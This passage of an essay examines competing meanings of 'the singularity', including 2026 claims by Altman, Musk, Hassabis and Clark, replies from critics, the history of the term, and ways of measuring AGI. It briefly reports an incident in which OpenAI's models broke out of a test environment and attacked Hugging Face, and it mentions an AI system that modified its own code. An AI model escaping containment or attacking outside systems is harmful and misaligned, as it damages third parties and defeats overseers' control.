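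Altman didn't explain what the later event would be. He was most worried about full recursive self-improvement, and said that AI companies would need to limit how fast and how far it goes. He also wanted to limit how much smarter than people models become, so that people "can still understand and make good predictions about the future" (quoted in Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). The later event might be an intelligence explosion, the creation of minds far more intelligent than ours, or the loss of our ability to predict the future, and these could happen years apart.

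Altman's "event horizon" metaphor fits his December remark better than his July one. A traveller who has crossed a black hole's horizon has not yet reached the singularity, so someone could be past the horizon in 2025 and on the eve of the singularity in 2026. But nothing that crosses a horizon can stop or turn back, and Altman now proposes that companies agree to limit how far they go. If such limits could work, nobody has crossed anything like an event horizon.

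### Hassabis's foothills

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, closed Google's annual developer conference in May 2026 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." According to Semafor, he and his colleagues had debated whether to end the show that way, and he wanted to be honest about how he saw artificial general intelligence. A few hours later he said that the singularity, at least as he interpreted the word, "means the era that we're in".

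Taken literally, this would be true in any century, since everyone lives in "the era that we're in". Hassabis presumably meant an era with some special feature, and he gave examples of what had changed in 2026: AI agents were starting to be useful, coding was "starting to work properly", and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. These are signs of progress, but he didn't say how much progress would make an era the singularity.

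Only months earlier, according to Digital Today, he had used the word differently, telling Bloomberg that the singularity was another way of describing the arrival of full AGI. He thought AGI was still a long way off, with about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. On that definition, the singularity hasn't begun, and "foothills" is a natural word for the stage before AGI. If "singularity" instead means the present era, it has begun and the foothills are its early part.

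The AGI version is clearer because it depends on something that might not happen. It also requires less than Vinge did, because AGI only has to match humans.

### Musk's hard takeoff

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, began saying that "we have entered the singularity" in January 2026. LaPresse (2026) reports that on a podcast published that month, he described it as a point of no return and linked it to AI surpassing human intelligence. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he said at Davos that month that AI "smarter than any human" might arrive by the end of 2026, and would arrive by 2027 at the latest. He expected AI to be smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031.

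By Musk's account, the singularity had therefore started before the kind of mind that Vinge used to define it existed. The two January statements are consistent only if "surpassing human intelligence" means something easier than being smarter than any human, such as outperforming an average person, or if entering the singularity means starting down a path that leads there.

At the end of the month, Musk described Moltbook, a social network where AI agents talk to one another, as the beginning of the singularity (Ma, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, 2026). In March, he told the podcast host Peter Diamandis that "we're in the hard takeoff" (transcript in StationLM, *Elon Musk*, 2026). His reason was that each AI model was largely built by the one before it and humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop". He thought the process might be fully automated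 by the end of 2026, and would be by the end of 2027.

On those dates, the takeoff would last at least nine months, and perhaps twenty-one, before AI could improve itself without people. That is slow for a "hard takeoff", which usually means one lasting days to months. Musk and Altman agree that the singularity has begun, but Musk's term "hard takeoff" and Altman's "gentle singularity" suggest that they expect it to unfold very differently.

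Musk gave the term another meaning when he told Diamandis that "it's called the singularity for a reason", because it is hard to predict what happens in it. Minutes earlier he had called it "a fairly comfortable prediction" that the economy would grow tenfold in ten years, or about 26% a year, barring something like a third world war. If he can comfortably forecast the size of the economy in 2036, he has not reached a strict limit on prediction, although he may be unable to foresee the details.

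In July Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that listed recent advances. *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reproduces the list: three mathematical results, many software vulnerabilities found by an Anthropic project, and an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in late July Musk also argued that "AI is already superhuman at many things."

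Electrek (2026) points out that in 2024 Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't arrive. The site also suspects that he was trying to distract from Tesla's falling sales. This record makes his forecasts less credible, but it doesn't show whether his description of the present is right. That depends on what he means by "singularity", which he has used in several senses.

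### The case for a singularity without a starting date

The best argument for treating the singularity as a period is that great changes rarely have a clear starting date. In the December conversation, Altman compared the present to the Renaissance and thought it would feel more like that than like the Industrial Revolution. Historians disagree about when either one began, but nobody concludes from this that they never happened. A Florentine in 1450 could have correctly said that something new was under way without being able to name the year it started.

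Vinge also allowed for a soft takeoff, a gradual transition in which people could dispute both when it started and when it finished. Someone who insists on an exact date before accepting that it is happening is therefore asking for more than Vinge did. But a soft takeoff is still a transition to smarter-than-human intelligence.

The way AI might speed up its own development also makes a single starting point unlikely. In 2025, Altman described several feedback loops. Researchers use AI to do AI research faster, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The money AI earns pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. He also imagined that people would later make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". Those robots might then dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, which could build chip factories and data centres.

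These loops can reinforce one another. Faster research makes AI more valuable, the extra income pays for more computers, and researchers can use them to run more experiments. Because each loop starts weakly, with people doing most of the work, and closes gradually, there would be no single day on which self-improvement began. In their account of intelligence explosions, Davidson and colleagues expected the software loop to close first and the loop involving factories much later.

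A singularity that begins gradually might still become abrupt, even if automation proceeds at an even pace. Suppose that each year AI takes over another tenth of the work of AI research and does its share almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research would be twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight, and ten times as fast after nine. When AI takes over the last tenth, no human work is left to slow it down. Real research also needs computers and experiments, so the final jump would be smaller, but most of the speed-up could still come at the end.

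### One smooth curve

To support his view, Altman wrote that humanity is climbing a long curve of exponential progress that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He asked readers to compare how the idea of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years had actually felt.

This is a plausible description of experience. People get used to new tools, and a change that looks absurd from a distance may be manageable when it happens month by month. But it has the same flaw as Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" when used as evidence that the singularity has begun, because every point on an exponential looks like this.

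If a quantity doubles every year, its gain over the next five years is 32 times its gain over the past five, whether the year is 1985, 2025 or 2065. Slower exponential growth produces the same curve over a longer period. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years, so a chart of it covering 175 years in each direction has the same shape as a chart of the first quantity covering five. If much larger gains ahead than behind were enough to show that people were in a singularity, they would have been in one for as long as growth had been exponential.

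Unlike an exponential, a faster-than-exponential curve looks different from different points along it. On the p = 2 path of the growth equation for intelligence, the gain over the coming year is at first about 1.2 times the gain over the past year, and after eight years it is three times. Doubling times that keep getting shorter would be a real sign that something had changed. Altman wrote that progress would "keep accelerating", but an ordinary exponential also gains more each year than the year before, so we can't tell from that phrase which curve he had in mind.

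The curve may not be smooth, either. Musk described AI progress to Diamandis as a series of S-curves. After each breakthrough, progress starts slowly, speeds up until it "looks like it's just going to go to infinity", and then hits diminishing returns until the next breakthrough. If he is right, a steep stretch may be the middle of one S-curve rather than the start of a lasting takeoff.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential", according to Axios. That term avoids some of this trouble because it describes a trend without implying that any date on it is special.

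### The replies

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to Altman and Musk soon after their July statements. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complained that none of the company leaders had defined the word and that, as far as he knew, only he had asked them to. He tried several definitions himself and argued that the world met none of them. People had not merged with computers, as Kurzweil expected them to, and they could still see some way into the future. Existing machines fell far short of Good's ultraintelligent machine and could do few of the tasks that Marcus thought an AGI should manage.

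Marcus also denied that AI had escaped human control, since people could still switch it off. He pointed out that someone at OpenAI had started the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face and had run it without the usual safeguards. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, until OpenAI shut them down.

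This is a good answer to anyone who treats the attack as proof of a singularity, but independence from people is a poor test in general. A machine far more intelligent than any human that did only what it was told would fail Jackson's test and still be the mind that Vinge predicted. Marcus's evidence that companies were quietly rehiring staff has a similar weakness, because it reflects how useful AI was to employers that summer, and a singularity might begin in a laboratory long before it changed hiring.

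Altman could also reply that Marcus tested for the end of the process. People who think the singularity is gradual don't expect abundance, superintelligence and brain implants in the first year. But if Altman rejects the usual end points as tests, he has to supply a test for the beginning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* objects that neither he nor Hassabis "named a threshold that would settle the question".

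Tom's Hardware is less convincing on economics. It argues that an intelligence explosion should make AI more capable for each unit of computing power, and that OpenAI's figures show the opposite, because its spending on running its models quadrupled during 2025 and its profit margin fell from 40% to 33%. But total spending would also rise if more people used the models for longer tasks, even if each task became cheaper, so these figures can't show what a given level of ability costs.

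Unlike Marcus, who doubted that anyone knew what the word meant, Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter insisted that it "has a precise meaning", which they credited to Vinge's 1993 essay. On their account, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, setting off change too fast for people to predict or control. In their reply, published by the University of Sydney (2026) on 31 July, they concluded that the singularity had not arrived.

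The conclusion follows from their definition, but that definition is stricter than Vinge's, which doesn't require the new mind to improve itself. The word also can't have one precise meaning if Sandberg could find nine in the literature. They are right that the claim that we are "in the singularity" is empty until someone says what would make it false.

### Gradual change and a crossed threshold

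Altman's phrase "in the singularity" combines the claim that the change is gradual with the claim that it has gone far enough to count. People can accept one claim without the other. Marcus doubts that there will be "a single magic moment" that later generations call the singularity, because intelligence has many dimensions and machines advance faster on some than on others. He therefore partly agrees with Altman but denies that the world is anywhere near the threshold. Musk thinks the world has crossed the threshold, but in a hard takeoff rather than gradually.

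Gradual change is not evidence that we have already passed a threshold. No exact minute separates day from night, but noon is clearly not night. A gradual process can also cross a sharp line, as in Sandberg's example of machine intelligence rising steadily past a fixed human level.

People who say the singularity has begun need a condition that marks its start, and the obvious ones are too easy to meet. If machines only have to be "superhuman at many things", the singularity began decades ago, since computers have long beaten everyone at arithmetic and have beaten the world's best chess players since the 1990s. If machines only have to help design better machines, it also began decades ago, because engineers have long used computers to design chips. A useful condition has to state how general the ability must be, or how much of the work machines must do.

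Kahn reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun that year. Clark defined it as the moment when AI speeds up scientific progress to a pace that humans struggle to keep up with, and credited this definition to Vinge. People can check whether AI has reached that point, and in mathematics it looks plausible that it has. Some observers expect mathematicians to need months, perhaps years, to understand OpenAI's October proofs.

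Clark's definition is harder to meet in other sciences, because many of them depend on experiments that take time. Altman said in December that experts gave him very different predictions of how far AI could speed up biology and medicine when data are limited, and that he had no strong intuition himself. Clark's definition also bases the threshold on the pace of discovery, which Vinge treated as a consequence of smarter-than-human minds. Many AI systems could together publish more proofs than people can read, even if none of them were better than a good mathematician.

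## How the word came to cover unrelated change

People began using the word more loosely almost as soon as Vinge introduced it. He recalled that at an AI conference in 1982, the year he first used the term, someone in the audience thought one version of the singularity had happened centuries ago. In that version, human society and its machines gradually merge into a single superhuman whole.

In September 1998, near the end of the discussion that Hanson had organised, Vinge complained that conversations about his idea usually "spread out to things quite different". He thought this happened because any notion of great change brings to mind many things that people might call a singularity. Three days earlier, in a message to the same list headed "been there, done that", Damien Sullivan had argued that companies were already superintelligences, since they build things like the Boeing 747 that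 no one person fully understands. Sullivan loosened what counts as a mind but kept Vinge's requirement that a greater mind cause the change, which many later writers dropped.

### Keeping the effect and dropping the cause

*Singing the Singularity* (Treder, 2009), an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives several definitions. The organisers of that year's Singularity Summit described an "event horizon" in the predictability of technology, following the creation of strong AI or the enhancement of human intelligence. The institute's encyclopedia described a point when events accelerate so much that "normal unenhanced humans" can neither predict nor understand them. The encyclopedia's definition named no cause, so Treder added that people usually assume it will be an intelligence explosion.

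His third definition was Kurzweil's, which also describes fast change and its impact. A commenter on the article guessed that 10,000 times as many people had become fans of the singularity through Kurzweil's work as through the Singularity Institute's forums. The number is rhetorical, but the commenter was probably right that Kurzweil's version was the one most people had come across.

If the singularity doesn't have to have a particular cause, almost any impressive technology can count as part of it. Explaining the Future contrasts the Singularity Institute's narrow definition with the looser one that it shares with Singularity University, which links the word to "exponential and disruptive technologies". The site describes the singularity as a "hoped-for 21st century equivalent of the Industrial Revolution" that should bring mastery of 3D printing, synthetic biology and nanotechnology,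 and perhaps ways to turn any kind of waste into food. Human engineers might achieve much of this without help from a smarter mind.

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008 to teach executives and entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies, and it used the word "singularity" very broadly. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute, the organisation that had defined the word most narrowly, sold the university the Singularity name and the annual Summit. Soon afterwards the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

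Calum Chace's book *The Economic Singularity* (2016) applied the word to job losses. Chace meant the point at which machines can do most people's work better and more cheaply, leaving most people permanently unable to find paid work. He distinguished this from the technological singularity. William Nordhaus had used "economic singularity" a year earlier to mean a sharp acceleration in economic growth. In Nordhaus's version, wages can rise sharply even as workers' share of income shrinks, while in Chace's, most people earn no wages at all. Someone who reads that economists see no sign of an "economic singularity" could easily draw the wrong conclusion about jobs.

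### Three schools and what happens when they mix

Yudkowsky (2007) gave each of his three schools a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim of Accelerating Change is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

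The core claim of the Event Horizon school is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, the source of all progress so far, making the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school is that minds smarter than the smartest humans could use their intelligence to become smarter still. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until intelligence reaches physical limits far above the human level.

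The core claims support one another, which probably explains why writers move between them without noticing. If technology is accelerating, somebody may build a smarter mind sooner. If that mind can improve itself, change will speed up again and the future will become stranger.

The strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky pointed out that extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the Event Horizon's strong claim. It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion's, because progress would stop following the old curve once minds running on fast chips were doing the research.

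If computing speed keeps doubling every two years, computers become almost four times as fast in three years and nine months. In the speed explosion that Yudkowsky described in 1996, the first doubling also takes two years, but each later one takes half as long as the one before, so computers become sixteen times as fast in the same period.

People make errors when they combine parts of each school's argument, a mixture Yudkowsky called "Singularity paste". They might take a date from a smooth curve, as in Accelerating Change, predict a sudden takeoff on that date, as in the Intelligence Explosion, and then say nobody can know what the takeoff would involve, as in the Event Horizon. But the curve can't date anything after the takeoff begins, and if nobody can know what follows, that includes whether it will be wonderful or terrible.

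Yudkowsky also thought a definition was not enough to make a school of thought. The Extropians' old FAQ defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what would make that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow from it.

Sandberg later agreed that three groups of meanings dominate, and noted that Bostrom had pointed this out in 1998. But he listed all nine, with people or groups who had used most of them:

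| Meaning | What happens | Used by | Needs a smarter-than-human mind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and society changes with it | Kurzweil, Smart | No |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more | Flake | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky | Yes, as most writers mean it |
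| Emergence of superintelligence | Somebody creates smarter-than-human intelligence | Singularity Institute | Yes |
| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict | Vinge | Not always |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen | Not always |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings bigger payoffs and more instability, then a crisis | Sornette, West | No |
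| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | Extropians' questions and answers, Modis | No |
| Infinite progress | Some rate of progress becomes infinite by a fixed date | Few, if any | No |

Sandberg warned that writers often conflate things that will probably, but not necessarily, happen at the same time. He noted that even Vinge's 1993 essay uses several of these meanings. At least five of the nine meanings in the table describe changes that could happen in a world where humans remained the most intelligent beings, which shows how far the word had spread by then.

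### The word as an insult

Yudkowsky complained of a fourth meaning he called "Apocalyptism", which arises when someone reads "a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity", misses all three arguments and concludes that some crazy nerds expect something huge to happen. Treder reported that some people called the idea the "Rapture of the Nerds", after the Christian belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven. In this use, "the singularity" refers to a group of believers and their hopes, and no event could count as its arrival.

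Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* makes a more careful version of this complaint. Its author becomes suspicious whenever a "soothsayer" predicts that the biggest event in human history will happen in the soothsayer's own lifetime, and would like to hear someone forecast it for 2525 or 7510. This is a good reason to check Kurzweil's dates closely, since he has said he hopes to live long enough to benefit. But it doesn't weaken Good's argument, whose strength doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the conclusion to be true.

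Treder thought believers invited the comparison with religion by insisting that the singularity was both possible and desirable. Commenters replied that he had taken this description from a declaration Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager and had since disowned. Although Treder mocked the singularity in one sense, he considered it reasonable to expect it in another, as "some sort of intelligence-driven discontinuity", probably before 2100.

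### One date for many events

Other writers still apply the word to AI, but only require it to match humans, not exceed them. In *AGI/Singularity*, a page that the research firm AIMultiple updated in November 2026, Dilmegani defines AGI as AI that matches human abilities across all tasks and says that the singularity is "also called" AGI. Discover's *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human* introduces the singularity as a point when AI irreversibly surpasses the human mind, but a few sentences later it treats AI reaching human level as the same event.

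Superintelligence could arrive long after AGI. According to Dilmegani, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 550 people about both in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of AGI, and a 75% chance within about thirty. By those estimates, anyone who reports the respondents' date for AGI as the date of the singularity could be decades too early.

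Dilmegani's chart shows the "anticipated year of the singularity", based on eleven surveys, the views of individual researchers and several prediction sites. These predictions are about different events. In 2019 Baobao Zhang asked 296 experts when machines would outperform the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, and half said before 2060. In a 2018 survey by Ross Gruetzemacher, the threshold was 99% of paid tasks and the corresponding date was 2068. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect the first "weakly general" AI in 2028 and the first general AI in 2033. Users of Manifold, a prediction market, expect an AI to pass a demanding Turing test in 2034.

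None of these questions is about a mind that surpasses the most capable humans. Musk's forecast in the same collection is about such a mind, and his date is 2026. The collection gives Kurzweil's date as 2045, but he expects human-level AI by 2029 and a vast expansion of intelligence in 2045. If the page is about AGI, it should list 2029 for him.

Mixing the questions also makes the trend hard to read. Dilmegani concludes that respondents expect the singularity earlier and earlier. Two surveys of AI researchers are good evidence that opinion has shifted. They used nearly identical questions in 2022 and 2023, and the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved from 2059 to 2047. The forty-year gap between Gruetzemacher's 2068 and Metaculus's 2028 is much weaker evidence, because the Metaculus forecasters were a different group predicting an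 easier event.

### A record in translation

In December 2022 the Italian company Translated (2022) announced that it had measured how fast the world was approaching "singularity in artificial intelligence". Its press release defined this as the point when AI equals human intelligence. The company based its measurement on how long professional translators took to correct machine translations.

Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* defines "time to edit" as the time a translator spends checking and correcting a passage, divided by the number of words in it. The company had records of more than two billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. A translator needs about one second a word to check a colleague's good translation, so Translated set its "point of singularity" at one second a word.

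According to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), time to edit had fallen from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds. That is roughly a fifth of a second a year, so a straight line reaches one second in 2027. TNW reported that getting there would take "around five years", and Translated elsewhere said about six. The decline would have to slow soon after that, because the same line reaches zero in about 2032 and translators will always need some time to check a text.

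The sample limits what the trend can show. Translated counted only jobs into six European languages for which it had plenty of data. It also removed sentences that needed no edits, which are the machine's best results, because it thought they gave no information about editing time.

Suppose flawed sentences always take two seconds a word to correct and perfect ones take one second a word to check. If the share of perfect sentences rises from 20% to 80%, the average for all sentences falls from 1.8 seconds a word to 1.2. The average that leaves out perfect sentences stays at 2 seconds. Translated may therefore have understated the machine's progress. It also compared this filtered average with a target based on checking perfect sentences.

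The forecast is still useful for the translation business, but it is weak as a forecast of the singularity because it infers general intelligence from translation. The company Translated argued that language requires an accurate model of reality, and that many AI researchers consider solving translation the closest thing to producing AGI. Better translation probably is some evidence of broader ability. But a program could translate contracts perfectly and still be unable to design an experiment, just as Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 without being able to do anything else.

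Translated wrote on the same web page that "Machines won't ever replace humans", and it forecast a tenfold rise in requests for professional translation. Yet PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* defined the singularity as the moment after which technology replicates itself uncontrollably, and reported that Translated thought this was likely to follow once machines matched human translators. The article added that it is hard to say whether improvement in language models predicts such a moment. TNW was more careful and called the company's definition questionable.

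More than three years later, OKDIARIO's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026) still gave the current time to edit as "closer to 2 seconds". If the trend had continued, it would have been about 1.3 seconds by then. Either progress had stalled or, more likely, the site had repeated the old figure, in which case its "four years" was counted from an outdated starting point.

### One remark and several definitions

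Altman's statement in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity" came without a definition, so journalists had to supply one. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, on the Turkish site Teknoblog, inferred one from Altman's other remarks. The headline of Mullick (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’ era*, calls it an era, while the summary calls it a threshold. Several other outlets gave full definitions within two weeks:

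| Report | Date (2026) | What the singularity is | What a reader would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Küstür, Teknoblog | 26 July | A change that advances quietly, unlike the sudden, uncontrolled break in science fiction | Whether the change has gone far enough to count |
| ABC News | 27 July | A threshold at which the technology can improve itself, bringing rapid progress that may be hard to control | Whether AI can improve AI |
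| Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune | 27 July | AI that surpasses humans | Whether AI is better than people, and at what |
| Tom's Hardware | Late July | Machines design ever better successors and outstrip human intelligence | Both of the above |
| Axios | 6 August | The moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution | Whether AI has started to speed up AI research |

AI agents in a laboratory might make the training of new models a little faster each month while still making mistakes that no competent researcher would. That would meet Axios's definition, and arguably ABC News's, but not Fortune's. If a machine outthought every human but its makers never let it work on AI, it would meet Fortune's definition but not Axios's. Only a machine that both outthinks people and designs better successors would meet Tom's Hardware's definition.

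ABC News also attributed its own definition to Altman. It reported him as claiming that AI had reached a threshold where it "can improve itself", but none of its quotes from him are about self-improvement. A reader could have concluded from this that OpenAI had achieved recursive self-improvement. Ten days later, Axios reported that the industry had not yet fully achieved it, and that humans still chose the research goals and checked the results.

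Fortune's article also uses more than one definition. It opens with AI that surpasses humans and reports Altman's view that this moment has arrived, but later describes humanity as "on the cusp" of an era when technology will exceed human abilities. It also describes Kurzweil's version as an unmistakable break and quotes an analyst who thinks a singularity would include losing control of AI. A year earlier, in the same magazine, Kahn (2025) suggested that Altman might be right about the event horizon because researchers had built an AI system that modified its own code.

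Tom's Hardware attributed its definition to Good and Vinge and wrote that Altman was "invoking" it. Altman had mentioned neither of them on the podcast, as far as the reports show. Vinge's definition also required only a smarter-than-human mind, not a self-improving one. When Altman said in December that humanity was on the eve of the singularity, Sanders gave another definition in Newsweek, in which AI advances so fast that it "transcends human control and comprehension". Sanders also warned that the singularity has "no agreed measurable threshold".

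The journalists drew on definitions that each have a respectable history. The outlets mostly disagreed about what "singularity" means, but someone who read two of the reports might have thought they disagreed about the state of AI.

### When a broader meaning does no harm

Many extended uses of the word mislead nobody. Singularity University's name isn't a forecast. Chace put an adjective before the word and explained what he meant. Marco Trombetti, who runs Translated, has precisely defined singularity in translation. Wooten sets out his definition for other translators in *Human Translation Skills Needed Today and After the Singularity*. By this definition, a machine must deliver a translation within half a second, at less than a thousandth of the cost of a human one, and a professional must be able to edit it faster than a colleague's work.

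Wooten uses this definition to ask which skills translators will still be able to sell, such as preparing source texts, training the software and checking its results. He mentions universal translators and the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, but says he is leaving them for other articles. His advice would be just as good if he replaced "singularity" throughout with "cheap, fast machine translation that is easier to edit than a colleague's".

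The same substitution shows where the word changes what people are claiming. PC Gamer's article would claim that machines will soon match human translators and that humanity will therefore be obsolete, which doesn't follow. Dilmegani's chart would need several labels instead of one, and there would no longer be a single year to anticipate. There is nothing to substitute for the word in Altman's July remark.

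A qualifier such as "translation" narrows the meaning of "singularity" only while people keep using it. The company Translated now writes about the "translation singularity", which its *The Future of AI Translation* defines as the moment when AI consistently matches top human translators at scale. But its 2022 announcement used both "singularity in translation" and "singularity in AI", with the second in the headline. OKDIARIO promised "this singularity" within four years in its headline, and said only at the end of the article that it was "not proof that machines are about to outthink humanity".

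## Whether machines have matched or exceeded human intelligence

Using one of these definitions means deciding whether a machine has matched or exceeded human intelligence. People who equate the singularity with AGI require a machine that matches human intelligence, while those who follow Vinge require one that exceeds it. Altman and Marcus disagreed in the summer of 2026 partly because they applied different standards.

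Exceeding people at a single task is too weak a standard for superintelligence. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that a basic calculator would be superintelligent by that standard, because it surpasses everyone at arithmetic. Dogs might qualify too, since they are better than people at catching drug smugglers. Requiring more abilities excludes the calculator, but a usable standard must also specify which people the machine has to equal or beat, how often it must succeed and how much help it may have.

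### Four choices

A machine's intelligence could be compared with that of a typical adult, the best expert in each field, or humanity as a whole. Outperforming the best expert in each field is a stricter test than the narrow definition sets, which is that a machine surpass every person in general intellectual ability. A machine could meet that definition and still lose to the best chemist at chemistry, just as a champion decathlete may be the best all-round athlete but would lose to specialists in most of the ten events.

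The number of abilities is harder to settle because nobody has a complete list. AI Myths quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that every known intelligence is specialised and that a human's is "specialized in the problem of being human". If he is right, "general" can only mean covering the range of things that people do. AI Myths also says that only narrow AI exists and that such systems are typically useless outside their one task. That was true of chess programs, but a single language model can now write code, solve mathematical problems and read charts.

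Reliability matters because small error rates add up. A system that gets each citation in a legal brief right 99% of the time will produce a fifty-citation brief with no mistakes only about 60% of the time. People make mistakes too, so a fair test of whether a machine matches them compares its error rate with theirs.

People may help a machine by choosing the problem, suggesting a method, picking the best of several answers or correcting the final one. A result that depended on all of this help shows what the people and the machine can do together, but it may not reveal much about what the machine can do alone.

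### Thresholds from 1965 to 2025

Good's ultraintelligent machine must far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity, but it need not surpass humanity as a whole. Bostrom's superintelligence, in the wording that AI Myths quotes, must "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Outperforming people in many domains is easier than doing so in all of them. Bostrom also allowed the advantage to come from speed, or from a large collective of lesser minds, so a superintelligence need not contain any single brilliant mind. Neither definition specifies how reliable the machine must be or whether humans may help it.

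*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with several levels of performance and treated autonomy as a separate scale. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches the median of adults who have the relevant skill, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rated narrow and general systems separately, so the chess program Stockfish was superhuman but narrow, while ChatGPT was general but only emerging. Morris and colleagues thought no general system was yet competent, which would require reaching the median on most cognitive tasks.

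Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compared machines with a well-educated adult instead. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests, and gave each a tenth of the total score. A system with 100% is an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
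| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a later model that solved a famous open problem would score no higher in that subject. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to measure what educated individuals can usually do, not the combined expertise of all of them. OpenAI has since released several generations of GPT-6 models, which would probably score well above GPT-5's 57%. Whether any of them could reach 100% depends heavily on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

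That zero also shows a weakness in the equally weighted total, because a system that can't retain anything new between sessions could still score 90%. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system is generally intelligent. To address this weakness, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the ten scores with a formula whose exponent, p, controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. With p = 0.5, it scores about 49%. With p = 0, the formula multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero.

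The choice of formula affects how close to AGI a system appears to be, but not what counts as AGI, because a system reaches 100% only with full marks for all ten abilities, whatever the value of p.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses definitions of AGI, credits this approach with fixing the abilities in advance, so that nobody can drop one that a system is bad at without openly revising the definition. But the paper also notes that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether it is enough for a system to perform well with a person prompting it.

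### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

Forecasts also depend on which threshold is used. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey gave "high-level machine intelligence" an even chance of arriving by 2047, and "full automation of labor" an even chance by 2116.

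The forecast dates for the two events are 69 years apart, although the events sound almost identical. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation is possible when machines can do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents considered particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a whole job, such as a surgeon's, may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not.

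A gap this large suggests that the researchers had no clear idea of either event, so neither date deserves much confidence. They also answered almost three years before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

Both questions also differ from the narrow definition of the singularity because they include cost. A mind that cost a billion dollars a day to run could be smarter than any human without doing every task more cheaply than human workers.

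### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that machines have exceeded the best humans at something difficult. The model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts attempted about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems it published on as fully solved, and another 27% as solved in special cases. By this count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried.

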